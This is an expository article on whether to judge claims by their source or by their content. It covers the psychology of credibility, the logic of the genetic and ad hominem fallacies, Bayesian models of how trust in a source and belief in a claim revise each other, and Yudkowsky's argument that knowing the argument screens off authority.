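# Judging Claims by Their Source or by Their Content

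## What it means to judge a claim by its source or by its content

Source-based judgement means believing or doubting a claim because of who makes it, while content-based judgement means doing so because of the claim's evidence, its logic and its fit with what one already knows. The source is the person, institution or publisher that makes the claim or answers for it. Psychologists study how people combine the two kinds of judgement, and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, ask when each is rational. The subject is broad because people get most of their beliefs from others rather than from their own experience, as Bromme (2022) notes in *Informiertes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft* ("Informed trust in science").

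Suppose a doctor tells a patient that drug B works better than drug A, and the patient cannot run a trial herself. If she judges the claim by its source, she asks whether the doctor knows the research on these drugs and whether the maker of drug B pays him. If she judges it by its content, she asks for the figures. Suppose they are the ones in *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020): of the patients who took drug A, 98 got better and 49 did not; of those who took drug B, 63 got better and 21 did not. Three quarters of the patients on drug B got better, compared with two thirds on drug A, so the doctor is right. Most people notice the 98 and conclude that drug A is better. *Beware of vested interests* cites earlier research in which only 30 to 40 per cent of people read such a table correctly, fewer than if they had guessed.

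So a patient who insisted on seeing the evidence could easily have rejected a true claim that a more trusting patient would have accepted. Even with the figures, she would still have had to rely on other people, because she did not count the patients herself and could not tell whether those on drug A were sicker to begin with. Most content-based judgements about science ultimately depend on testimony, a statement offered as true by someone who can be held to it.

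Rainer Bromme, a psychologist at the University of Münster, distinguishes first-hand evaluation, which addresses the question "What is true?", from second-hand evaluation, which addresses the question "Whom can one believe?" His example is the worry that mRNA vaccines might affect a person's genes in the long run. Someone can test the claim against her own observations and prior knowledge, or she can admit that she does not understand mRNA and trust the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. She can also do both, by picking experts she trusts and letting them explain. Bromme warns that once she has followed the explanation, she may feel that she has judged the matter herself, when she understands only a small part of immunology and still relies on the experts for the rest. He also thinks that people prefer first-hand evaluation by default and look at the source only when a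 claim clashes with what they already believe.

Researchers disagree about how much laypeople should try to judge scientific claims by their content. *Who Speaks for Science?*, a 2021 paper on science education, concludes that consumers of science should assess the speaker's credibility rather than the evidence, because imitators of science invite readers to judge for themselves and then give them cherry-picked data. That danger is real, but the advice underestimates laypeople. According to a 2020 literature review, *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, they rightly rate an argument as stronger when more evidence supports it, though they sometimes neglect earlier studies when they estimate how likely an effect is. In *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information*, Bielik and Krell (2025) propose a third kind of evaluation, in which readers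 examine how their own biases and experiences affect their interpretation of what they read. This is useful as a check on the other two kinds, but it gives readers no new reason to believe a claim.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and their neighbours

Several words for the qualities of a source are easily confused. Expertise is a source's ability to know the truth about a matter. Trustworthiness is its willingness to say what it believes to be true. Reliability is how closely its statements match the truth, which depends on both expertise and trustworthiness. Reputation is what others believe about a source's reliability, usually based on its record. Authority is a position that entitles a source to pronounce on a matter, or that leads people to defer to it.

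A source can have expertise, trustworthiness, reputation or authority without having the others. An obscure pharmacologist at the company that makes drug B, who keeps quiet about a bad trial, has only expertise. A friend who sincerely recommends the drug because she felt better after taking it is trustworthy but has no means of knowing what it did. A television doctor who reads out whatever his sponsors send him may have an excellent reputation. A newly appointed health minister with no medical training, whom few people believe, still has the authority to announce which drug the state will pay for. Reliability requires both expertise and trustworthiness, but not reputation or authority. For example, a night nurse who keeps careful notes on how patients respond and reports them honestly is reliable, even if she is unknown outside her ward.

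Laypeople separate some of these qualities. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked 237 people to read an invented scientist's blog post about a drug for enhancing mental performance, and to rate him on 18 pairs of opposites such as "competent–incompetent". The ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers labelled expertise, integrity (honest, fair) and benevolence (moral, considerate). Integrity and benevolence correlated at 0.63, while expertise and benevolence correlated at only 0.37. This gives some support to grouping integrity and benevolence as trustworthiness, even if readers can tell them apart. The researchers dropped the pair "reliable–unreliable" because it belonged to two clusters, as one would expect of a compound quality.

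### Surface features

A patient who reads about drug B on a website also sees a clean layout, fluent sentences, technical vocabulary and a long row of footnotes. These are surface features, which belong to the presentation rather than to the argument or the author's identity. Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen, psychologists in the Netherlands, treat them as a separate category in their 3S-model. As Lucassen, Muilwijk and colleagues (2013) explain in *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation*, a reader can use semantic features, such as accuracy and neutrality; surface features, such as length, images and the number of references; or source features, meaning the reader's past experience with the source. Semantic features are useful only to someone who knows the topic, while surface features require a general sense of what careful work tends to look like.

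Lucassen and colleagues had 40 school pupils, undergraduates and doctoral students think aloud while each judged ten Wikipedia articles, half of them on topics the participant knew. People made more remarks about whether the text was correct when they knew the topic, and relied on surface features when they didn't, with comments like "There are images everywhere, which seems trustworthy to me." The undergraduates and doctoral students trusted the better articles more than the poorer ones, but the pupils did not. The pupils read Dutch articles that the researchers themselves had graded, so the groups differed in more than skill. Surface features can be useful on Wikipedia, where longer and better-referenced articles tend to be better, but they do not reveal errors. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, factual mistakes slightly lowered the trust of readers who knew the field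 but did not affect the trust of novices.

Readers mistake polish for content largely because they take in both through the same act of reading. Bromme describes the fluency effect, a rule of thumb by which a statement seems truer the easier it is to process. A sentence in clear type, for example, seems more plausible than the same sentence in type that is hard to read. In the related easiness effect, laypeople are less inclined to seek further expert advice when a scientific claim comes in simple language, because understanding a statement feels much like seeing that it is correct. If readers already hold a view, this effect appears only when the simple text agrees with them. An explicit warning that the topic is complex weakens the effect.

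How polished a text is also affects how readers judge its source. Hendriks and colleagues point out that online readers often cannot see an author's face or check an affiliation, so they may infer expertise and intentions from spelling, syntax and technical terms. These effects can conflict, since plain wording makes a claim easier to believe while jargon can make its author look like an expert.

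### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, treat the two kinds of judgement as part of a theory of how communication persists. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers sometimes do better by misleading them. If listeners had no defence, listening would stop being worthwhile. They therefore propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which guard against being misinformed. This vigilance is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions because everyone is watching everyone else a little.

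The rival view is that people believe first and check later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues supported it with an experiment in which participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted during the signal FALSE, they tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also object on logical grounds that if people check only when circumstances call for it, some process must already be detecting those circumstances.

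Vigilance towards the source means judging "who to believe" by assessing a person's competence and benevolence, which correspond roughly to expertise and trustworthiness. Both vary with the occasion, so one might generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Tracking such differences takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression of a person. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

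Vigilance towards the content concerns "what to believe". Some statements are believable whoever makes them, such as a logical proof, or a remark in French that the speaker can say a few words of French. Others are disproved by being said, such as "I am mute" spoken aloud. Most fall in between, and the listener compares them with the few background beliefs that came to mind while understanding them. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22, but the listener thought Gil was a doctor. The two conflict because medical training takes too long, so the listener can doubt Lucy or doubt that Gil is a doctor. A conflict over content can thus lower confidence in a source. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this adjustment precise.

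Speakers can want a claim accepted because of its source or because of its content. Someone who says he has a seashell in his pocket expects to be believed because he says so, while someone who sets out a proof expects listeners to judge the argument itself. The philosopher Paul Grice, whom Sperber and colleagues quote, wrote that with a proof "the premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker.

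### Hard cases

A single feature of a text can give a reader different kinds of reasons for a judgement. Two thought experiments help to separate them. In the first, the speaker changes but the words stay the same, and any reason that disappears was about the source. In the second, the wording changes but the substance stays the same, and any reason that disappears was about the surface. Reasons that survive both changes are about the content.

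A reader can use a cited reference to judge a claim by its surface, its source or its content. One participant in the Wikipedia experiment approved of an article because every claim had a reference, which is a surface judgement. A reader who is impressed that the footnote names a famous journal judges by source, though the source is the journal rather than the author. A reader who opens the study and finds that it supports the claim judges by content. Lucassen and colleagues class even a careful weighing of each reference as a surface strategy. That is reasonable in a model of which parts of an article people attend to, but it groups counting references with evaluating them.

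A confident tone is a surface feature, because it disappears when someone rewrites the sentence neutrally. It can still tell us something about the source. A speaker who commits herself firmly has more to lose if she turns out to be wrong, and listeners treat expressions of certainty as such commitments. This reasoning applies only when others can find the speaker afterwards, since someone who posts anonymously risks nothing by sounding confident.

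A first-person report is first-hand evidence only for the speaker. Someone who hears "I took drug B and the pain was gone within an hour" has only the speaker's word, so accepting that the pain went away is second-hand evaluation. Whether the drug made it go away is a further question, and there the listener can reason about the content, since headaches, for example, often pass by themselves. The report still seems stronger than "Somebody told me it works". *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) reports three experiments on this difference. Other things being equal, claiming to have seen something made a statement more believable and made the speaker more accountable if it proved false, while claiming to have heard it from someone else lowered both. This may be partly because information degrades as it passes from person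 to person. But anyone can say "I saw it", and the results on accountability suggest that the phrase also works as a pledge.

Suppose an anonymous document alleges that the maker of drug B hid a trial in which patients died, and gives the hospital, the dates and an internal file number. The reader does not know the source, so they seem to have only the content to go on, and they can check some of it. Confirming that the hospital ran a trial on those dates does not confirm the deaths. But details that outsiders could not have looked up can show that the writer had access, which is evidence of expertise. Checking the content therefore lets the reader partly judge the source without knowing who it is. The judgement is only partial because a malicious insider would also get the file number right, so the writer could still be lying about the rest.

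### When "consider the source" is a fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against judging claims by where they come from. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of evaluating a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who dismisses a senator's reasons because the idea came to her in a dream. The ad hominem fallacy is the same mistake applied to the person arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* distinguishes three forms: abusive (rejecting a woman's plan for the wetlands because of her arrest for hunting without a licence), circumstantial (rejecting a factory owner's pollution study because it serves his interests) and tu quoque, or "you too" (rejecting a neighbour's advice to exercise because she never exercises herself). The ad verecundiam fallacy is misplaced trust, accepting the word of someone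 who is not an authority on the matter.

The case for the textbook rule is that a belief's truth doesn't depend on who holds it. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it. But Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, shows that a belief's origin is often good evidence of whether it is true. If someone with normal eyesight formed the belief by looking at the mat from a few feet away in daylight, the belief is very probably true, and the only reason for thinking so is how it was formed.

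Klement also finds that a reliable origin supports a belief, but an unreliable origin does not refute one. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from it removes a reason for holding the belief but gives no reason to believe the opposite. An origin counts against the claim itself only if it is anti-reliable, producing falsehoods more often than truths, and such origins are rare. If a politician adopts a position on gun control because of a poll, that gives voters no reason to think the position is wrong.

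Philosophers have made similar concessions about personal attacks. According to Scientific American, Douglas Walton holds that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when a person's character bears on the point at issue. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further and argues that a form of argument that is sometimes legitimate cannot itself be a fallacy, because a fallacy is by definition a mistake in reasoning.

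Whether to judge a claim by its source depends on whether the claim rests on the speaker's word. If the doctor only asserts that drug B is better, a payment from its maker is relevant, because the patient has nothing else to go on. If he gives an argument whose premises she can check elsewhere, the payment doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. The factory owner's study falls between these two cases. Readers did not take the measurements, so his interest is a fair reason to want someone else to repeat them, but not to conclude that the factory breaks the law.

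Suspicion of a source can also lead people to examine the content more closely. Gierth and Bromme showed participants a table from an invented study of chocolate milk and memory, together with a man's tweet about it. In every version of the tweet, he misread the table in support of his own position. He was introduced as a university scientist, a spokesman for public health insurance or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer. Participants interpreted the table more accurately when the lobbyist defended his company's product than when he argued against it. For the scientist and the insurance spokesman, the side he took made no such difference.

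## How source reliability and the plausibility of a claim inform each other

In the chocolate milk experiment, what people knew about the source affected how accurately they read the content. Content also affects how people judge the source. A stranger who says that the Earth is flat loses credibility by saying it. So a listener who hears a claim has to revise both how likely they think it is and how far they trust the person who made it. Probability theory supplies a rule for revising both at once, and experiments suggest that people roughly follow it. The same rule can also lead two reasonable people to disagree more after hearing the same reports.

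### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule states how probable a hypothesis H should seem to someone who has just learned a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / (P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H))

P(H) is the prior, the probability she gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The rule is easier to use with odds. She multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H), to get her new odds. A ratio above 1 raises her belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

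Suppose a patient thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that drug B is better than drug A, or odds of 1 to 4. She believes her doctor would recommend drug B 60 per cent of the time if it were better and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. His recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises her odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Now suppose she learns that the maker of drug B pays him, and thinks he would recommend it 50 per cent of the time even if it were no better. The ratio drops to 1.2, and the recommendation raises her estimate to only 23 per cent. The payment matters because it makes him more likely to recommend the drug when it is no better, though it is no evidence about the drug itself.

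This patient has a fixed opinion of her doctor, but listeners usually have to work out a source's reliability as they go along. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the main accounts of how they should do this. The simplest comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

### A witness who may be guessing

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable witness reports only the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true. The listener does not know which kind she is facing. She gives the claim a prior probability h and the witness a probability r of being reliable.

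When the witness asserts the claim, either a reliable witness has reported a truth, which had probability hr, or an unreliable one has happened to say it, which had probability a(1 − r). The total probability of the report is the sum of the two. The claim is certainly true in the first case and has its old probability h in the second, while the witness is reliable only in the first. Dividing by the total gives the listener's new opinions:

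Belief in the claim = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

Reliability of the witness = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

With r and a both at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Prior belief in the claim | Belief after the report | Reliability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

When a witness asserts a claim that a listener found very unlikely, she comes to believe the claim a little more and almost stops trusting the witness. Her belief rises because this witness is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 whatever her prior. Her trust falls because few claims this improbable are true, so someone who makes one is probably guessing.

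Trust in a source rises when h, the prior probability of the claim, is greater than a, the probability that an unreliable source would make it, and falls when h is smaller. An improbable claim therefore doesn't always lower trust in its source. Suppose a listener's trust in a stranger is 0.5, and he tells her that ticket 4,517 won a raffle with 10,000 tickets. The prior probability is 1 in 10,000, but so is the chance that a stranger picking a number at random would name that ticket. Her trust in him stays at 0.5, and her belief that ticket 4,517 won rises to about 0.5. If he is holding that ticket himself, a is higher because he might be boasting. With a at 0.1, her belief in the claim reaches only about 0.001, and her trust in him falls to about 0.001 as well.

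Real sources do not answer by tossing a coin, as the model assumes unreliable ones do. Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption as a description of the listener's ignorance, since she rarely knows how an unreliable source arrives at what it says. A more serious weakness is that the model does not allow a reliable source to make honest mistakes. A witness who answers the same question "yes", then "no", then "yes" cannot be reliable in this sense, so the listener's trust in her drops to zero.

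Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows every degree of reliability, from always right, through random, to always wrong. The listener has a probability distribution over these degrees, and its mean, M, is her probability that what the source says is true. The likelihood ratio is M / (1 − M). If M is 0.75, her beliefs about the claim change exactly as in the table. If M is below 0.5, she considers the source anti-reliable and treats whatever it says as evidence for the opposite.

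One implausible claim can be enough to reach that point. A listener who knows nothing about a stranger might give equal weight to every degree of reliability, which puts M at 0.5. A single claim with a prior of 0.05 lowers it to 0.35. If the stranger then makes a second claim, on a question about which she was undecided, her belief in it drops from 0.5 to 0.35 because he said it. That seems too harsh on someone who has said one odd thing. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, a listener may form more accurate beliefs by ignoring the possibility that a source is one.

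### Separating expertise, trustworthiness and bias

Both of these models combine expertise and trustworthiness into a single measure of reliability. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) separates them. According to the summary in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025), experts in this model have accurate beliefs and non-experts have random ones, while trustworthy sources say what they believe and untrustworthy sources say the opposite.

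In the idealised version of the model, if a listener is 90 per cent sure that a source is an expert and 90 per cent sure that it is trustworthy, its claim has a likelihood ratio of about 6. If she is still 90 per cent sure of its expertise but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it is trustworthy, the ratio falls to 0.3, and hearing the claim should make her think it less likely to be true. If she also puts the chance that it is an expert at 20 per cent, the ratio is about 0.8 and she can more or less ignore the claim. A liar is more informative if he knows the truth, because she can infer the opposite of what he says.

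Harris and colleagues ran two experiments in which people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had endorsed it, and the ratings broadly matched the model. According to Young and de‐Wit, the model's predictions in this and a related study accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in average ratings between conditions. Those figures somewhat overstate how well the model fits, because averaging hides differences between individuals and Harris and colleagues adjusted some of the model's parameters to fit the data. David Lagnado, a psychologist at University College London, reports a similar test with witnesses in legal cases, who differed in trustworthiness and access to accurate information. The model explained 87 per cent of the variation in ratings of guilt in a study of 101 people and 70 per cent in a study of 102.

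Young and de‐Wit think that these models miss what matters most in politics. Suppose a politician has defended one disastrous policy after another because her own party passed them. A listener who has concluded only that she is unreliable should expect her to be wrong about her party's successful policies too, and so to condemn them, when in fact she will praise them. Young and de‐Wit therefore add bias, a tendency to assert whatever suits one side whether or not it is true. This explains why people find a source more persuasive when it speaks against its own side, since loyalty can hardly be the reason a government supporter calls a government policy harmful.

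To test the model, they showed 145 British participants dialogues set in an invented democracy, in which James tells Anne what a source has said about a new government policy. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supported the government, the opposition or neither consistently. Participants rated the sources and estimated how much Anne should now believe in the policy. The researchers entered each person's ratings of the sources into the model without adjusting anything to improve the fit, and its predictions broadly but not perfectly matched the estimates. Using an invented country made the test cleaner by keeping out participants' own political loyalties, but it means the study doesn't show how well the model describes partisans.

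### When a source passes on an argument

A source may simply assert a claim, but often it reports evidence instead, as when a doctor tells a patient that her blood test shows a raised marker for a disease. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call these the testimonial and transmission aspects of reliability. Unless the listener can check the evidence herself, the source's reliability limits how much that evidence can change her mind.

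Suppose one trial result is 99 times as likely if a drug is safe as if it isn't, and another is only 1.5 times as likely. A listener who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the drug is safe moves to 0.99 if she sees the first result for herself, and to 0.60 if she sees the second. If she hears about them from a source with r at 0.6 and a at 0.5, she reaches only 0.79 and 0.56. No result from this source could take her past 0.80, because someone who makes up results can make up an impressive one. Doubts about the source reduce the effect of strong evidence far more than that of weak evidence, so the effects of source and content multiply rather than add.

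Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, looked for an interaction between source and content in people's judgements. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues on four topics. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, which he read either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. Ratings were higher for the better source and for more experiments, and the two together were more convincing than their separate effects would predict. This interaction was statistically clear but small. Its F value, which compares the variation an effect produces with random variation, was 8, against 248 for the source and 102 for the evidence.

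In a second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. The strongest message cited laboratory tests, a weaker one quoted enthusiastic athletes, and the weakest praised the bubbles and the name. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or the circular email. The source made a significant difference only for the athletes' endorsements, which changed the students' beliefs more when they came from the watchdog.

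This result is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a stronger likelihood ratio makes the most difference in the middle of the probability scale and little near the ends. But several other possible results would also have been consistent with it, so the experiment is stronger evidence against simple addition than for Bayes' rule. Even the laboratory tests from the watchdog brought average belief to only 7.6 out of 10. Hahn and colleagues think this may be the highest level of belief an imperfect source can produce, although people also tend to avoid the ends of rating scales.

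Hahn and colleagues also describe related work on faint praise. A reference letter that says only that James is punctual and polite can make readers think he is less suitable for university, because they notice what the writer left out. The effect depends on how expert they think the writer is, and it can reverse if the letter then gives another argument in his favour.

### How surprising claims affect trust

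The experiments with Dave and FIZZ measured only how convincing people found the claims. Collins and colleagues asked whether a claim also changes what people think of its source. Most theories of persuasion had treated source and message as separate influences, so they gave no obvious reason why a plausible message should make its author look better.

In their first experiment, 99 people, mostly recruited through Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing they found claims on six topics. One claim was that drinking plenty is a good remedy for a severe cough. In the unexpected version, the remedy was valium. Participants then learned that Michael, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, had made the claim, and they rated it again. Another 131 people rated Michael's reliability before and after learning what he had said. Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments on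 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 79 people in each. The average changes, on scales from 0 to 10, were as follows.

| | Lund | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, when a reliable source made the claim | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief, when an unreliable source made the claim | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

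The increases in belief and trust fit the witness model, and so does the loss of trust at Lund. On Mechanical Turk, the loss of trust was only 0.20, which could easily be due to chance. It was probably small because the claims weren't surprising enough. In the belief experiments, the Lund participants gave the unexpected claims an average initial rating of 2.96, while those on Mechanical Turk gave them 4.31, close to the middle of the scale. The model predicts little loss of trust for a claim that listeners find only slightly unlikely.

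The falls in belief are a bigger problem for Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a source that merely guesses leaves belief unchanged. Collins and colleagues take them as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, or tending to say the opposite of the truth, as in Olsson and Angere's model. But participants first saw the claim with no source attached, and may have assumed that it came from someone sensible. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove that support, even if they did not consider him anti-reliable.

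A final experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants imagined overhearing Michael recommend either drink or valium for a cough. Michael then told them that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes, and participants rated this claim. Those who had heard the sensible advice rated it 0.64 points higher than those who had heard the surprising advice. A third group, which heard only about Fluentem, rated the claim 0.09 points lower than the sensible-advice group and 0.56 points higher than the surprising-advice group. This suggests that surprising advice hurts a source more than sensible advice helps, but Collins and colleagues regard both comparisons with the third group as inconclusive.

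*Dynamic source credibility and its impacts on knowledge revision* (2024) found that readers revised their judgements of a source whether their initial opinion of it was high, low or neutral. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) found that trust in a source fell after it made an unlikely claim and recovered when independent sources made the same claim.

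### A record on familiar questions

A listener can learn most about a source by asking it questions she already knows the answer to. In the witness model, a single wrong answer to such a question shows that the source is unreliable. With a at 0.5, each right answer doubles the odds that it is reliable, so three right answers raise her estimate of its reliability from 0.5 to 0.89. If the source then makes a claim she had given a probability of 0.05, she raises that probability to 0.47, compared with 0.14 for a source without a record. Because the claim seemed improbable to her, her estimate of the source's reliability also falls, to 0.44.

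Sperber and colleagues describe three-year-olds' preference for accurate informants, which suggests that children use a source's record to judge its later claims. In a typical experiment, a child watches two adults name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball, while the other calls it a shoe. Each adult then gives a different name to an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. The child tends to use the name given by the adult who was right about the ball. Children therefore apply what they learned about the adults from familiar objects to an unfamiliar one. This doesn't prove that they estimate probabilities, since they might simply avoid an adult who behaves oddly.

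In *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, Hu and Ho (2024) model how a listener uses a source's claim about a familiar topic to judge its claim about an unfamiliar one. The listener has some experience of broccoli and none of avocado, and a source rates how healthy each is. From the broccoli rating, she infers how much the source knows, whether it is trying to inform her and whether it is biased. The model assumes that knowledge and helpfulness carry over to avocado, while bias can differ from topic to topic. Hu and Ho measure the source's credibility by how close her conclusion about avocado comes to that of a naive listener who takes the rating at face value.

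In their simulations, a listener with mixed experiences of broccoli gave more credibility to sources with moderate ratings and less to those with extreme ones. A listener whose experiences had all been good gave more credibility to a source that gave the highest rating and, as her experience grew, less to sources that gave any other rating. No people took part, so the simulations only show what follows from the assumptions. Under those assumptions, if broccoli is only moderately healthy but a listener's few experiences of it happened to be good, she will trust an enthusiast over someone who rates it correctly, and will also take the enthusiast's advice about avocado.

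### How reasonable people drift apart

That listener's mistake is harder to correct because people start from different experiences. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that a new bypass has reduced traffic in her town, while Ben puts the chance at 10 per cent. Both initially give each of the town's two newspapers an even chance of being reliable. The *Herald* then reports that traffic has fallen, and the *Courier* reports that it has not. With a at 0.5, after reading both reports, Ann's trust in the *Herald* rises to 0.60 and her trust in the *Courier* falls to 0.07, while Ben ends up with 0.07 for the *Herald* and 0.60 for the *Courier*.

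The *Herald* then reports that the town's new reading scheme works, and the *Courier* reports that it does not. Ann and Ben had both given the scheme a 0.5 chance of working, but Ann's belief now rises to 0.77 and Ben's falls to 0.23. They have read the same four reports, started with the same trust in both papers and followed Bayes' rule without error. They disagree about the scheme because their earlier disagreement about traffic led them to trust different papers.

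This may help explain why people who disagree on one political question often disagree on other, logically unrelated ones. Collins and colleagues stress how easily the process can start. A claim only has to seem unlikely to lower trust in its source, and people hear far more claims that seem unlikely than claims they know to be false.

Anti-reliability makes matters worse. If Ann came to think that the *Courier* was usually wrong, each of its reports would make her less inclined to believe what it said, and she and Ben could draw opposite conclusions from the same article. Collins and colleagues give the example of someone who hears a distrusted source say that climate change is real and concludes that it must be a lie. They also report that in simulated societies whose members follow Olsson and Angere's model, opinion typically splits into opposing camps. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024),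 in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief*, conclude that when an authority debunks a false belief, people who reason rationally about the debunking may become less polarised, stay as they were or polarise further.

### Whether to call this rational

"Rational" here means that a person's new beliefs follow from her old ones and the evidence by the rules of probability. Ann has good reason to grade the newspapers by her own opinions and then rely on those grades to form more opinions, though this might seem circular. If she ignored how plausible a report was, she would have to trust someone who says that the Earth is flat as much as anyone else. She also doesn't use the papers to strengthen her original opinion. Her belief about the bypass is still 0.90 after all four reports, because the *Herald* and the *Courier* cancel each other out.

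In practice, Ann would find it hard to avoid reasoning in a circle. Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling a series of reports. The correct way is to consider them all together, starting from one's original opinions of the claim and the source. The convenient way is to update after each report and use the results as the new starting point. Suppose both newspapers repeat their positions on the bypass in a second article. Ann stays at 0.90 if she considers all the articles together, but climbs to 0.97 if she updates step by step. She ends up higher because she has counted her own opinion twice: her belief in the bypass raised her trust in the *Herald*, and that extra trust now raises her belief in the bypass.

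If Ann updates step by step, her final belief depends on the order in which she reads the articles, which Merdes and colleagues find hard to regard as rational. Yet they doubt that real people could do otherwise, because Ann would have to remember every report she had read and recalculate from the beginning each time. It can be fully rational for disagreement to spread from one question to another. But if Ann and Ben move further apart on the bypass itself after reading the same articles, they have either made the mistake of updating step by step or already trusted the sources to different degrees.

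The priors are another weak point, because Bayes' rule does not require anyone to start from sensible opinions. If the bypass has in fact reduced traffic, Ben has reasoned as well as Ann but come to trust the wrong newspaper. In Olsson and Angere's model, a listener's priors can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim, which Merdes and colleagues call problematic. They argue that neither that model nor Bovens and Hartmann's solves the bootstrapping problem of how to establish that a source is reliable without relying on beliefs that may be no better founded.

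The usual solution is to judge sources by outcomes. Doctors can trust a pregnancy test because researchers have compared its results with who turned out to be pregnant, so prior opinions hardly matter. Ann and Ben could likewise compare the two papers' election forecasts with the results, which would bring their levels of trust closer together. But many disputed questions never produce an outcome that both sides accept, and a paper that forecasts elections well may still be biased about the bypass.

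Young and de‐Wit say that their model describes the problem people have to solve, and that people may solve it without performing any Bayesian calculation. Experiments have also long found that people change their minds less than Bayes' rule prescribes. In the classic experiments, participants watched an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and estimated which of several mixtures it contained. Their estimates changed too little with each draw.

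Hahn and colleagues reply that the participants may have been right to revise their beliefs cautiously, because they had only the experimenter's word that the draws were random. In such studies, the experimenter had usually fixed the sequence in advance. But this defence can excuse almost any failure to revise beliefs, since participants with little enough trust would be justified in ignoring the chips. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much participants trusted the experimenter before the draws began.

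## When knowing the argument makes the author irrelevant

The participants in those experiments had to trust the experimenter because they could not look inside the bag. Someone who had counted the chips would not have cared who was drawing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, generalized this point in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He argues that anyone who fully knows the argument for a claim learns very little more from knowing who made it.

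### From truth to argument to expert

Yudkowsky imagines that Arthur hears two equally surprising statements about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives any reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. He then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's explanation depends on several unsupported steps. Both insist that their explanation is the best they could give to anyone. Arthur again gives David's statement a 90 per cent chance of being true and Ernie's 10 per cent.

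The difference between a good source and a good argument appears when Arthur learns more. He asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, and their references check out. He asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which also turn out to be equal, whether strong or weak. If Arthur can follow the technical arguments, he should now give Barry at most a minor advantage over Charles, but he should still think David is far more likely to be right than Ernie.

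Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes:

truth of the claim → quality of the argument → expert's belief

The chain contains several assumptions. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, experts notice those arguments and change their minds accordingly, and nothing else connects what experts believe with what is true. If Arthur learns that an expert believes a claim, he can infer that good arguments for it probably exist, and therefore that it is probably true. If he already has the arguments, he doesn't need the inference. In symbols:

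P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)

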